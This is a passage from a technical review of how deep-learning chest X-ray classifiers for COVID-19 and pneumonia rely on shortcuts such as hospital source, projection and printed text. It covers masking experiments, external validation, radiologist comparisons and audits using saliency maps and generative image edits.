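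Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on networks trained for the diagnosis itself. In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, they proposed it as a routine check called "ROI Hide-and-Seek" (ROI means region of interest). According to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, the team used two versions of COVID-Net and two standard networks. Networks trained on images without the lung region were about as accurate as those trained on only the lung region.

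### Covering the lungs after training on whole images

Researchers can train a model on whole images and cover the lungs only in the test, to find out whether it uses the margins even when it could have learned from the lungs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth*, with 93,203 radiographs from PadChest. Their five labels were pneumonia, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and atelectasis, in which part of a lung has lost its air. They did not study COVID-19.

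The researchers prepared five versions of each image: the whole image, one with the lungs cut out along their exact outline, one with the rectangle around the lungs blacked out, one with only the lungs, and one with only the rectangle. Blacking out the rectangle hides the shape of the lungs, which remains visible in an exact cut-out and can carry information about disease. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version and tested them on all five.

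When the training and test images had the same masking, every version gave good results. The AUC for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. For pneumonia, it was at least 0.74 even with the whole rectangle removed.

The networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, for all five labels. *Mask of truth* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports 0.86 for effusion without the lungs, 0.47 with only the lungs and 0.91 with only the rectangle. Effusion is not the best example, though, because the fluid lies outside the lung and may remain visible without the lungs. An enlarged heart is also visible in these images.

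Pneumonia is a stricter test because its main signs are inside the lungs. The networks trained on whole images also scored near or below chance on pneumonia when tested on the lungs alone. When the team enlarged the mask over the lungs step by step, the AUC for pneumonia fell but stayed above 0.5 until the whole image was black. So networks that had seen the lungs throughout training still responded to cues outside them, which the experiment with AlexNet could not show.

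Lungs on a black background look unlike anything in these networks' training data. That alone can make a network fail, so failure on such images does not show that the networks ignored the lungs. Sourget and colleagues compared the features that a network computed for whole and masked images, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of features point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.90 with the lungs removed and 0.76 with only the lungs kept. They caution that this difference may simply reflect how many pixels each masked image shares with the whole one.

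The team also tested a simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the radiograph's projection. Its AUC was 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. Networks can infer all three variables from a radiograph, so some of the score without lungs may come from them. But the pneumonia AUC with the lungs covered was 0.74, well above 0.60, so the margins must have supplied other predictive information.

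The researchers used SHAP, which covers patches of an image and measures how the output changes, and found that a network detecting enlarged hearts used both the heart and the pacemaker. On images with the lungs covered, SHAP also marked areas near the edge, and the researchers could see no reason for this.

### When the mask becomes a cue

Sourget and colleagues repeated the procedure on photographs of the retina, using networks trained to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc. The AUC was 0.68 on whole photographs, 0.58 with the disc removed, and 0.44 with the rectangle around the disc removed. The test can therefore give the result expected from a model without a shortcut.

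The glaucoma result became less reassuring when the team took networks trained on the disc alone and slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. The AUC rose to 1.0. The networks were responding to the size of the disc, which the mask revealed exactly but which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. In chest images, a mask that follows the lungs could likewise reveal lung size, which differs between children and adults and between image collections.

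### A radiology resident and a second collection

To see whether the images without lungs still contained signs that a doctor would recognise, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 test images, three for each combination of label and masking. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two of them. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask had removed only the lungs.

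The comparison is small and not quite fair. The only reader, a resident, did not know the projection and also found many of the whole images difficult. The resident had to name the conditions present, whereas an AUC only measures whether positive images tend to score higher than negative ones. Still, the result of 2 of 35 makes it unlikely that the networks were mostly using ordinary signs of disease that the mask did not cover.

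The resident's result cannot tell an artifact from a real sign that radiologists have not noticed, since a doctor would miss both. A test at another hospital is more informative, because a real sign of disease should appear there too. The team tested all their networks on 22,004 whole images from the NIH collection, with these AUCs:

| Training images | Pneumonia | Effusion | Enlarged heart | Atelectasis | Pneumothorax |
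|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Lungs removed, exact outline | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Lungs removed, rectangle | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Only lungs, exact outline | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Only lungs, rectangle | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The networks trained without the rectangle around the lungs had an AUC for pneumonia of at least 0.74 on PadChest and 0.52 on the NIH images. This drop would be expected if they had learned cues peculiar to PadChest. But networks trained only on the lungs, which do contain signs of pneumonia, scored hardly better on the NIH images, at 0.55, so a low NIH score does not show that the training images lacked such signs. None of the networks trained on masked images had seen whole images in training, so the switch to whole images may have lowered their NIH scores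 as well as the change of hospital.

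## COVID-19 classifiers on new sources and with same-hospital controls

A network can identify an image's source from its margins, so an obvious remedy is to crop the image to little more than the lungs. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried this with better images than most teams had used, then tested their networks on sources not used in training.

### Better images, cropped to the lungs

The team used 655 COVID-19 images from three hospital collections: BIMCV-COVID-19+ from the Valencia region of Spain, COVID-19-AR from Arkansas, and V2-COV19-NII from Hannover in Germany. The controls were 1,069 images of other pneumonia from the NIH collection, CheXpert and PadChest, all taken before the pandemic. Using these sources avoided low-quality figures copied from articles and avoided comparing adults with small children.

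A segmentation network outlined the lungs in each radiograph, and the team cropped the image to a rectangle around them. If the outline was blank or the crop was less than half the size of the original, they discarded the image. Cropping removed most of the dates, letters and arrows near the corners.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.997 in an internal test on a mixture of sources. They thought the score suspiciously high because expert radiologists find it hard to diagnose COVID-19 from a chest radiograph alone. They also listed the test data behind 15 earlier results. Only one result came from a test on an unseen source, and that classifier correctly identified just 40% of the negative images.

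### Keeping the training and test sources apart

The team next trained networks on one source of COVID-19 images and one source of pneumonia images. They tested each network on held-out images from those two sources and then on images from the other four sources.

| COVID-19 source in training | Pneumonia source in training | AUC, seen sources | AUC, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
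| Valencia | PadChest (also Valencia) | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score comes from only 30 images, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the 0.38 comes from 947 images and is much stronger evidence. It is below chance, like the lowest score in the experiment with the lungs covered, which is a sign of misleading source cues. Ben Ahmed and colleagues compare the network to a radiologist who picks out COVID-19 cases by the year of the image, which is easier than reading the lungs.

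The researchers chose the second pair of sources to reduce cues that reveal which source an image came from. Both collections came from the same regional health system, and one team had prepared both in the same way. The network's score on seen sources fell slightly and its score on unseen sources rose, as expected if it had fewer source cues to learn. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned some real signs of disease, though most of its performance still seemed to come from confounders.

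An AUC of 0.63 is weak evidence that a classifier detects real signs of COVID-19, because some shortcut cues are shared between sources. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspected shared cues when the Valencia network labelled 88% of the Arkansas images correctly and the Hannover network only 68%. But every Arkansas image was COVID-19 positive, so the Valencia network may just have been more likely to label any image positive.

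### Why the cue survived

Cropping removes cues outside the rectangle, but Dack and Dai showed that the heart and lungs alone can reveal an image's source. The cropped image also still includes the ribs, the spine and any tubes or wires that cross the chest.

BIMCV-COVID-19+ and PadChest came from the same region but still differed. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) report in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* that BIMCV-COVID-19+ came from 11 hospitals. PadChest came from only one. The two collections also came from different years, so new machines or software could have made their images distinguishable.

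Ben Ahmed and colleagues add two possible shortcuts that would apply even within one hospital. Sicker patients are more likely to lie down for the X-ray, and a COVID-19 ward may have its own machine, which leaves identifiable marks on every image. Their image selection could have strengthened the link with severity, because when a COVID-19 patient had several radiographs, they chose one from the most severe stage of the illness. They describe no such choice for the controls.

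### Fine-tuning on the new sources

As a possible solution, the team continued training a network on 80 COVID-19 images from Valencia and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, two sources absent from its earlier training data. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Valencia images and from 12% to 94% on the CheXpert images. Before this additional training, the network had classified 88% of the CheXpert pneumonia cases as COVID-19, a larger share than for the real COVID-19 cases.

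Ben Ahmed and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning helps a network ignore source-specific features and learn more robust ones. However, all the new COVID-19 images came from Valencia and all the new controls from Stanford, so the network could have reached the same accuracy by learning to tell the two sources apart. Testing on sources used in neither round of training could have distinguished these explanations. The team concludes only that a model can be adapted to work locally.

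They also made saliency maps with Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that most affect a network's output. They expected a sound classifier to respond mostly to the lungs and one that relied on shortcuts to respond to irrelevant regions. They describe the maps as inconclusive and could not tell whether the network still used shortcuts. Even clear maps would not have settled the question, for the same reason as with COVID-Net.

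### Patients from one emergency department

A classifier cannot infer the label by recognising the hospital if the COVID-19 patients and the controls came to the same hospital in the same week. Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, used such a test set, made up of 110 consecutive patients with suspected COVID-19 at a hospital in Monza, Italy, from 14 to 19 March 2020. Every patient had a bedside radiograph and a laboratory test, which was positive for 74 and negative for 36.

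An ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks had an AUC of 0.81 on these patients (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.87). Maguolo and Nanni, who cite 0.80 from an earlier version, note that this is much worse than other published results but avoids the problem of recognising the dataset.

The training set was less clean. It had 250 images with COVID-19 and 250 without. The Monza hospital supplied 135 of each from the first two weeks of March 2020. The other 115 of each came from a second hospital, which had to take its controls from the same season of 2019. There, 87 of the 115 COVID-19 images were bedside (AP) images, compared with only 16 of the 115 controls. A rule that looked only at the projection would have had an AUC of

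(1 + 0.757 − 0.139)/2 = 0.81

at the second hospital, and 0.64 across the whole training set.

In cross-validation on these 500 images, the AUC was 0.89. It fell to 0.81 in the Monza test, perhaps partly because every image there was a bedside image from 2020, so neither projection nor year could help the networks separate positive from negative patients. Ordinary overfitting could also explain the drop, since accuracy on the training images was 0.99. Castiglioni and colleagues argue that the mixture of projections did not mislead the networks in the test, because the networks correctly classified 29 of the 36 negative patients. A network that treated every bedside image as COVID-19 would have classified all 36 as positive.

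### When a hospital has too few negative patients

Same-hospital data were hard to collect in an epidemic because most suspected patients were infected. Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020), in *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning*, assembled CORDA, a collection from a hospital in Turin. It covered patients with fever or respiratory symptoms who had a COVID-19 swab test in the second half of March 2020. Of its 447 radiographs, 297 came from positive patients and 150 from negative ones.

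In some experiments, the team balanced the classes by adding negative images from older public collections, which made an image's source partly predictive of its label again. For example, if 147 such images were added to CORDA, a rule that labels every Turin image positive would correctly classify all the COVID-19 cases and misclassify only the 150 Turin negatives, about half of all negatives. Its AUC would be 0.75 without using any information from the lungs.

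Tartaglione and colleagues equalised the contrast of the images, kept only the lungs, and tested each network on more than one dataset to look for hidden biases. They also warned that a network can acquire a bias during pretraining on a larger collection, before it is trained on any COVID-19 images. According to Maguolo and Nanni, their results ranged from chance to an AUC of 0.97, depending on the training and test datasets. A single score in that range means very little unless one knows where the controls came from.

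### The UK's national database

The UK's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database collected radiographs from 52 hospitals, with a laboratory result for every patient. In *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022), Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues used 18,133 of its images from 7,629 patients. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, and measured its performance after each cleaning step.

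| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| All images as collected | 0.72 |
| After removing abdominal and side-view images | 0.75 |
| AP images only | 0.81 |
| PA images only | 0.81 |
| AP images only, contrast equalised and lungs cut out | 0.88 |
| PA images only, contrast equalised and lungs cut out | 0.82 |

Scores on the internal test rose when researchers trained and tested on each projection separately. If projection had been inflating the scores, they should have fallen. Mixing the views may instead have made the lungs harder to read. The rows come from different sets of images, so they are not strictly comparable.

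A few example saliency maps of the uncleaned radiographs showed the strongest response at text in the corners. Staff at UK hospitals write "AP", "sitting" or "supine" on images taken in those ways, so the text can reveal that a patient was too ill to stand. After the team removed everything outside the lungs, the maps showed responses inside them. Aslani and colleagues take this as evidence that the network was using signs of disease, but the images no longer contained anything else. The network could also still have used the outline of the lungs as a cue.

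The scores came from cross-validation across the whole database, with no hospital held out. COVID-19 may have been more common at some of the 52 hospitals than at others, so a network could have scored higher by recognising the hospital. The paper gives no scores within hospitals and does not say whether the team kept each patient's images together when dividing the data. The AUC of 0.88 could therefore be partly due to hospital cues of the kind the pneumonia classifiers of 2018 used.

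### CAD4COVID-XRay and six readers

Two of the best-known studies avoided the problem of hospital prevalence by testing at a single hospital that had supplied no training images. They also asked radiologists to read the same images.

In *COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*, Murphy, Smits and Knoops evaluated CAD4COVID-XRay, a Dutch system adapted from commercial tuberculosis detection software. The developers retrained it on 22,184 pre-pandemic images to detect pneumonia in general, then on another 994 images, 512 of them of COVID-19. Some of the controls in this second set also predated the pandemic. The test set consisted of 454 patients with respiratory symptoms seen at another hospital's emergency department in March and early April 2020. All had a laboratory test, and 223 were positive.

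The system had an AUC of 0.81. Six readers sorted the same images into four categories: normal, abnormal without signs of pneumonia, pneumonia unlikely to be COVID-19, and pneumonia consistent with COVID-19. These categories gave three thresholds at which the team could compare the system's specificity with each reader's at the same sensitivity.

At the most sensitive threshold, the system did significantly better than all six readers. This comparison is not quite fair, because it counts every image a reader marked as abnormal as a COVID-19 diagnosis, even if the reader saw no pneumonia. At the strictest threshold, where only pneumonia consistent with COVID-19 counted, one reader did significantly better than the system, correctly identifying 93% of negative patients, compared with the system's 84%. Another reader did significantly worse, and the other four did about as well as the system.

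Only 26 of the 454 images showed pneumonia that the readers' consensus judged inconsistent with COVID-19, so, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, the test mostly measured whether the system could tell COVID-19 from normal lungs or from other abnormalities. Three members of the team worked for the company that developed the software, though others controlled the data.

### DeepCOVID-XR and five radiologists

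Wehbe, Sheng and colleagues trained and tuned DeepCOVID-XR, an ensemble of 24 networks, on 14,788 radiographs from a Chicago-area health system, 4,253 of them from COVID-19 patients. The controls were patients seen at the same sites between February and April 2020 who had tested negative. The team then tested the ensemble on 2,214 images from a held-out community hospital.

The system had an AUC of 0.90 and correctly classified 75% of the COVID-19 images and 93% of the others. About 5% of the test patients had also been X-rayed at one of the training hospitals, but removing them did not change the result.

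Five radiologists then read 300 of the test images, 134 of them from COVID-19 patients. The system correctly identified 95 of the 134, compared with 94 for the radiologists' majority vote. It correctly classified 152 of the 166 negative images as negative, compared with 148 for the majority vote. The AUC was 0.88 for the system and 0.85 for the majority vote, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.13).

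Most other comparisons gave similar results. Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues (2021), in *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model*, tested CovIx on 3,289 images from emergency patients with COVID-19 symptoms in Glasgow. *A comparison of Covid-19 early detection between convolutional neural networks and radiologists* reports a larger difference for the ensemble Ensemble4Covid, tested on images from patients' first visits.

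| Test | Network's AUC | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Monza, 110 patients | 0.81 | 0.71 and 0.75 (two readers, calculated) |
| CAD4COVID-XRay, 454 patients | 0.81 | About level with most of six readers at the strictest threshold |
| DeepCOVID-XR, 300 patients | 0.88 | 0.85 (consensus of five) |
| CovIx, 3,289 images | 0.86 | On a par with four |
| Ensemble4Covid, first visits | 0.85 | 0.71 (consensus of five) |

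The two Monza figures are calculated from the readers' yes-or-no decisions, using the same formula as before. Each reader found 47 of the 74 COVID-19 cases. One wrongly flagged eight of the 36 negative patients, and the other wrongly flagged five. Converting the networks' output to yes-or-no decisions gives 0.80. The networks did better, but the advantage is uncertain with so few negative patients. The radiologists also lacked the patients' histories, which they would normally have.

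### Performance in daily use

Sun and colleagues ran their classifier in real time at 12 hospitals in Minnesota, starting in November 2020. Before its release, the AUC was above 0.95 on public collections but 0.80 on the hospitals' own patients from July 2020. In use, the AUC fell to 0.70 and stayed near that level for 19 weeks. Applied Radiology's *AI Diagnostic Tool Underperforms in Detecting COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs* reports that the classifier's accuracy was 63.5%, significantly lower than that of radiologists who read the same images.

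The fall from 0.80 to 0.70 has several possible causes, including the dates of the training images. The team trained the network on COVID-19 cases from March to June 2020 and controls from October 2016 to early March 2020. Any change in equipment or procedure during the pandemic would have been a useful cue for telling cases from controls, even though the team had segmented the lungs. Such a cue would no longer help when all patients came from the same months.

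The live system's patients were also harder to diagnose. The July test included everyone with COVID-19, while the live system ran only on patients who had not already tested positive. These patients may have had milder or earlier disease, and the network identified severe cases better than mild ones.

DeepCOVID-XR similarly flagged a smaller share of the COVID-19 images taken before the patient's first positive result. Of the 1,192 COVID-19 images in its test set, it flagged 156 of the 263 taken before that result (59%) and 742 of the other 929 (80%). Pneumonia may have become more visible by the time of the later images. Staff may also move patients to another ward or use another machine once they know that the patients have COVID-19, and the published figures cannot separate these explanations.

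### Cues that remain inside a hospital

A later version of CORDA contains a machine cue. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* (Barbano, Berton and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset after it had grown to 1,601 images from four Italian hospitals. Some images came from computed radiography, in which staff scan an exposed plate in a separate reader, and others came from newer digital detectors. At the original Turin hospital, digital detectors produced 36% of the positive images and 9% of the negative ones. Classifying that hospital's images by detector type alone would give an AUC of 0.63.

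Adding hospitals also made the hospital predictive of the label again. One of the four supplied 156 positive images and no negative ones, and the share of positives at the others ranged from 34% to 80%. Scoring each image only by its hospital's share of positives would give an AUC of 0.74 on the full collection. Barbano and colleagues used a training method intended to reduce reliance on the hospital, but their network's AUC still varied from 0.75 to 0.89 between the three hospitals that had both classes, and from 0.72 on computed radiography to 0.91 on digital images. Differences in image quality may explain some of this variation.

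Other differences between the groups are harder to remove through study design. In CORDA, the positive patients were older, and staff had used a lower X-ray tube voltage for them, which affects contrast. In the DeepCOVID-XR test, 75% of the COVID-19 patients were inpatients, compared with 61% of the others. Severity is especially hard to balance because COVID-19 makes patients sicker, so matching patients by severity could remove some of the differences caused by the disease along with the cue.

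Still, some of these cues are too weak to explain the results. In the DeepCOVID-XR test, 99% of the positive images and 94% of the negative ones were AP images, so projection alone would give an AUC of 0.53. Inpatient status alone would give 0.57, even if a network could detect it perfectly from the image. The system's AUC was 0.90 at a hospital that contributed no training data, with controls from the same months. Much of this performance very likely came from features of the lungs.

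### Whether the networks saw more than radiologists do

DeepCOVID-XR was trained on laboratory results, but its scores mostly agreed with radiologists' opinions. Wehbe and colleagues found that its AUC was 0.88 when they used the laboratory result as the correct answer and 0.95 when they used the consensus of five radiologists. If the network had used signs that radiologists do not know, its scores should have differed from their opinions in ways that the laboratory test supported.

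The most typical images that the classifier labeled positive, correctly or not, showed the usual opacities of COVID-19 pneumonia. The typical negative images showed clear lungs or fluid around the lungs, which is rare in COVID-19. Radiologists already used all of these signs.

The scores are also about as high as known signs might allow. Murphy and colleagues cite a study in which 69% of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 had an abnormal radiograph on admission, and 80% had one at some point in their stay. A model that ranked every patient with an abnormal image above all the controls, but could only guess about the rest, would have an AUC of 0.69 + 0.31/2 = 0.85 on admission images. The AUC would be 0.80 + 0.20/2 = 0.90 if each patient's abnormal image were available. These estimates are rough, since other diseases also cloud the lungs and make the task harder, but they suggest that an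 AUC of 0.90 would be unsurprising for a model using only known signs, while 0.997 would be very surprising.

Barbano and colleagues tested whether a network could add to what radiologists see. Six radiologists read 100 images from a hospital outside the training data, first alone and later with the network's output beside the image. Their average AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.88. The gain came from the readers who had scored lowest alone, while some of the best did slightly worse. The study is small, and radiologists may ignore output they do not understand, but the results do not suggest that the network's output contained information the best readers lacked.

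Sun and colleagues found that their classifier did worst in mild disease, where detecting features invisible to the "naked eye" would have been most useful. They mention the early hope that AI would detect such features.

Ensemble4Covid is the main exception, with an AUC of 0.85 against the radiologists' 0.71. It may have detected a new sign of COVID-19, but it may also have detected faint opacities more reliably, combined known signs more efficiently, or used a cue such as the ward. Overall AUCs cannot distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could test for a new sign more directly by taking only the images that radiologists had judged free of COVID-19 and checking whether the network's scores still separated patients with positive laboratory tests from those with negative ones. If the scores did, researchers would then need to identify what in the images was responsible.

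## The University of Washington audit of COVID-19 classifiers

A poor score on new images suggests that a classifier relied on a shortcut, but it doesn't show which one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tried to identify the cues that classifiers used in an audit published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2021. DeGrave and Janizek were medical students doing doctorates in computer science at the University of Washington, where Lee runs a laboratory that develops methods for explaining how models reach their outputs.

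### Rebuilding the published classifiers

The published classifiers were hard to audit directly. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers share instructions for building a model instead of the trained model. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the images, so the same instructions can produce many different models.

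The team designed a classifier representative of those in dozens of studies, made hundreds of slightly different versions of it, and tested them on thousands of radiographs. If many of these models respond to side markers, the likely cause is the training images or the shared method, whereas a response in only one model could be an accident of a single training run.

Two models built by the same procedure can still rely on different cues, so the audit is evidence about what that procedure tends to produce, and only indirectly about any particular published model.

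### Worst-case confounding

According to the Allen School, the team suspected that the published classifiers were prone to worst-case confounding, in which all the COVID-19 images are in one dataset and all the others are in another. Technical remedies fail in that situation, and an earlier study from the same laboratory helps explain why.

Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert to detect pneumonia without using the projection. They added a small second network, the adversary, which tried to guess the projection from the classifier's pneumonia score alone. The two networks took turns training, and the classifier minimised

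loss for pneumonia − adversary's loss for projection

The classifier could therefore lower its total loss by making the adversary's predictions less accurate. Ideally, training ends when pneumonia scores have the same distribution in AP and PA images, so the adversary can do no better than chance.

The table compares this method with ordinary training and three simpler remedies. Each figure is an AUC for pneumonia from three training runs.

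| Training | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR (external) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| With the adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Projection supplied as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| AP images discarded until pneumonia rates matched | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Images sampled with different weights | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversary lowered the internal score by 0.044 and raised the external score by 0.036. Matching did worse on both, perhaps because it discarded 77,117 radiographs.

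If the adversary had to predict the dataset instead of the projection, the classifier could defeat it only by giving scores with the same distribution in both datasets. But if one dataset contains all the positive images and the other all the negative ones, the scores would also have the same distribution in positive and negative images, and the AUC would be 0.5. Any classifier that does better than chance on such data also distinguishes the datasets, so the penalty would penalize one that uses only signs of disease in the lungs as much as one that relies on the side markers.

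### Accuracy on new images

The team trained networks on a dataset built the same way as the datasets in the published papers. The networks did well on held-out images from that dataset. According to the Allen School, they were half as accurate on a second dataset, used to represent new hospitals. The team called this a generalisation gap and considered it strong evidence that confounders explained the high internal scores.

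The networks may still have learned something that transferred, even though half of nearly 100% is about what guessing would achieve if half the test images were positive. A fall in accuracy can exaggerate the decline in a network's ability to rank patients, because accuracy, in the strict sense, also depends on the classification threshold, which can transfer badly even when the ranking holds up. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH images and tested it on Stanford images without changing its thresholds. The share of edema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUC for edema at Stanford was above 0.82.

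The team then trained networks on the second dataset, whose images all came from a single region. The dataset's positive and negative images came from similar sources, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so the team expected less confounding. These networks also did much worse on external data, as did the earlier network whose COVID-19 and pneumonia images both came from the Valencia region.

This surprised the team, because researchers generally thought that confounding was less of a problem when the data sources were similar. But a drop in performance alone does not establish that networks use shortcuts, so the team had to find out what the networks were responding to.

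### Where the saliency maps pointed

The saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some radiographs. In others, they highlighted laterality markers, arrows or other text, the image corners, or the diaphragm, with or without the lungs.

Markers and corners contain no signs of disease, but the height of the diaphragm could give some information about how ill a patient is. It depends partly on how deeply the patient breathed in, and very sick patients often cannot take a deep breath. The Allen School nevertheless counts the diaphragm as diagnostically irrelevant.

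In their pneumonia study, Janizek and colleagues had made saliency maps with a method called expected gradients. It compares a radiograph x with many reference radiographs r. For each pixel i, it averages

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at r + a(x − r)

where f is the network's output and a is a random number between 0 and 1. In other words, the method moves gradually from a reference image to the real one and records how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. Added up over all pixels, the values equal the difference between the output for this radiograph and the average output for the references.

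As with COVID-Net's maps, this shows which parts of the image the network responded to, but not what it detected there. Janizek and colleagues saw the problem when they mapped a network trained to recognise the projection. The network used the side marker and printed text, but also pixels all over the image, including in the lungs. A pneumonia classifier that relied on projection could therefore produce a map centred on the lungs and appear sound.

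Chapagai and colleagues later measured how well such maps reveal mistakes. For each finding that their DenseNet-121 classified as positive, they calculated how concentrated the map was on the chest and tested whether this separated correct classifications from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.484 on NIH images, 0.487 on Stanford images and 0.618 on images from Hanoi. The distance between the network's output and its threshold, a simpler measure, did better on all three sets of images, with AUCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

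A simple calculation supports Janizek's warning against judging a model by a handful of radiographs. If saliency maps highlight something plainly irrelevant in one image out of five, the probability that five randomly chosen images will all look fine is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With 30 images, it is about 0.1%. Published examples are seldom chosen at random, so a few reassuring maps, like those for COVID-Net, are even weaker evidence.

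### Altering images with generative networks

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the output changes. The team used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They made radiographs without COVID-19 look like COVID-19 radiographs, and vice versa. The classifiers usually put the altered images in the opposite class. DeGrave concluded in Physics World that the generative networks had changed features the classifiers were using.

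If a classifier's output flips after a generative network alters a radiograph, at least one of the changes mattered. But the network can change the lungs, the contrast and a marker all at once, so the flipped output doesn't show which change was responsible.

Generative networks can also leave faint traces in the images they alter, and a classifier might respond to those traces. In the audit, though, one kind of edit raised the classifiers' scores and the other lowered them. Traces common to all the altered images would have moved the scores in the same direction every time, so traces could explain this result only if the two kinds of edit left different ones.

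A later editing tool made visible changes that its users had not requested. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added diseases to normal radiographs and gave the edited images to four pretrained chest models. All four changed their predictions for diseases that the team had not asked the tool to add. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts, because patients with one disease often have others. However, two radiologists found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images meant to show most other conditions, and in 92% of those meant to show edema, so some of the changed predictions may have been correct. An enlarged heart doesn't readily explain why adding edema changed the prediction for hernia, but Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes too subtle for people to see.

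DeGrave, Janizek and Lee worked with colleagues at Stanford to study five skin cancer classifiers, again using generative edits. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) describes how they trained a generative model for each classifier to make skin lesions look more benign or more malignant to it. Two dermatologists then examined what had changed. Some changes affected signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular dark pigment, and others affected doubtful signs, such as the amount of hair on the surrounding skin. Having specialists describe the changes helps identify features that might matter, but only those that people can see.

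### Swapping the printed text

The team took pairs of radiographs, one positive and one negative for COVID-19, and swapped the text on them, leaving nearly everything else in the images unchanged. The classifiers' performance depended on which text an image carried.

An invented example shows what such a swap can measure. Suppose a classifier gives these scores:

| Radiograph | With text from the positive image | With text from the negative image |
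|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Negative | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Changing the text moves the score by 0.25 for either radiograph. Changing everything except the text moves it by 0.65. This classifier would be using the text but relying more on the rest of the image. If it ignored text, the scores in each row would be equal.

A saliency map of the same classifier might mark both the text and the lungs without showing whether different text would have changed the output. Swapping the text between images tests this directly. It is also less drastic than covering the text with a black square, because the image still has ordinary writing in the expected place. A crude edit could leave visible edges around the text, so it would be sensible to also swap text between two positive images and check that the scores hardly change.

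The method works only for cues that researchers can move between images in a small patch, so it does not work for image sharpness or patient position.

### Patient position

The Allen School lists patient positioning and text markers among the cues the classifiers used. Driggs, who worked on the large review of COVID-19 models, describes the same problem in MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021). His group trained a model on radiographs of patients who were standing or lying down, and the model learned to predict serious COVID-19 from the patient's position. The article also reports that some models used the fonts in hospitals' image labels, because certain hospitals had more seriously ill patients.

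A font is easy to dismiss as a cue because it has nothing to do with the patient's body. The patient's position is harder to dismiss, since illness is part of the reason staff X-ray some patients lying down. A model that uses position may therefore predict severity quite well at many hospitals. But the prediction may tell staff little, because they already know that the patient could not stand.

The link between X-ray view and pneumonia can also reverse. In CheXpert, the pneumonia label was more common in PA images (3.9%) than in AP images (2.1%), although sicker patients usually have AP images. At a hospital where pneumonia is more common in AP images, a classifier that learned CheXpert's link would tend to underestimate pneumonia in patients X-rayed at the bedside.

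Patient position and X-ray projection affect the whole image, including the lungs, so covering the markers does not remove their effects. Portable scanners may also add "PORTABLE" or "SEMI-UPRIGHT" to the image, so swapping text between images can also swap a written clue to the patient's position.

Janizek and colleagues tested whether a classifier's pneumonia score reflected the radiograph's projection, without having to locate projection in the image. They trained a small network to predict projection or sex from the score. A large network could predict projection from the radiograph itself with an AUC of 1.0, and sex with an AUC of 0.9997. The small network could predict projection fairly well from the pneumonia score, but sex no better than chance. This makes sense because sex didn't help predict pneumonia in CheXpert, where it was almost equally common in men (2.39%) and women (2.42%).

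Even a perfect pneumonia detector's output would be slightly correlated with projection, because pneumonia prevalence differed between the views. Guessing the projection from its yes-or-no answers would give an AUC of (1 + 0.039 − 0.021)/2 = 0.51. The ordinary classifier's scores predicted projection considerably better than that. Some of the difference could still be legitimate, since other lung diseases that resemble pneumonia may also be more common in one view.

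In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) describe another test, generative editing, which showed that a classifier of patients' recorded race responded to the position of the collarbones. Collarbones look different in AP and PA images, and in that dataset the proportions of patients by race differed between the two views. Lang and Cole-Lewis treat such findings as hypotheses for further study, because an edit can show that a classifier uses a feature but not why the feature correlates with the label.

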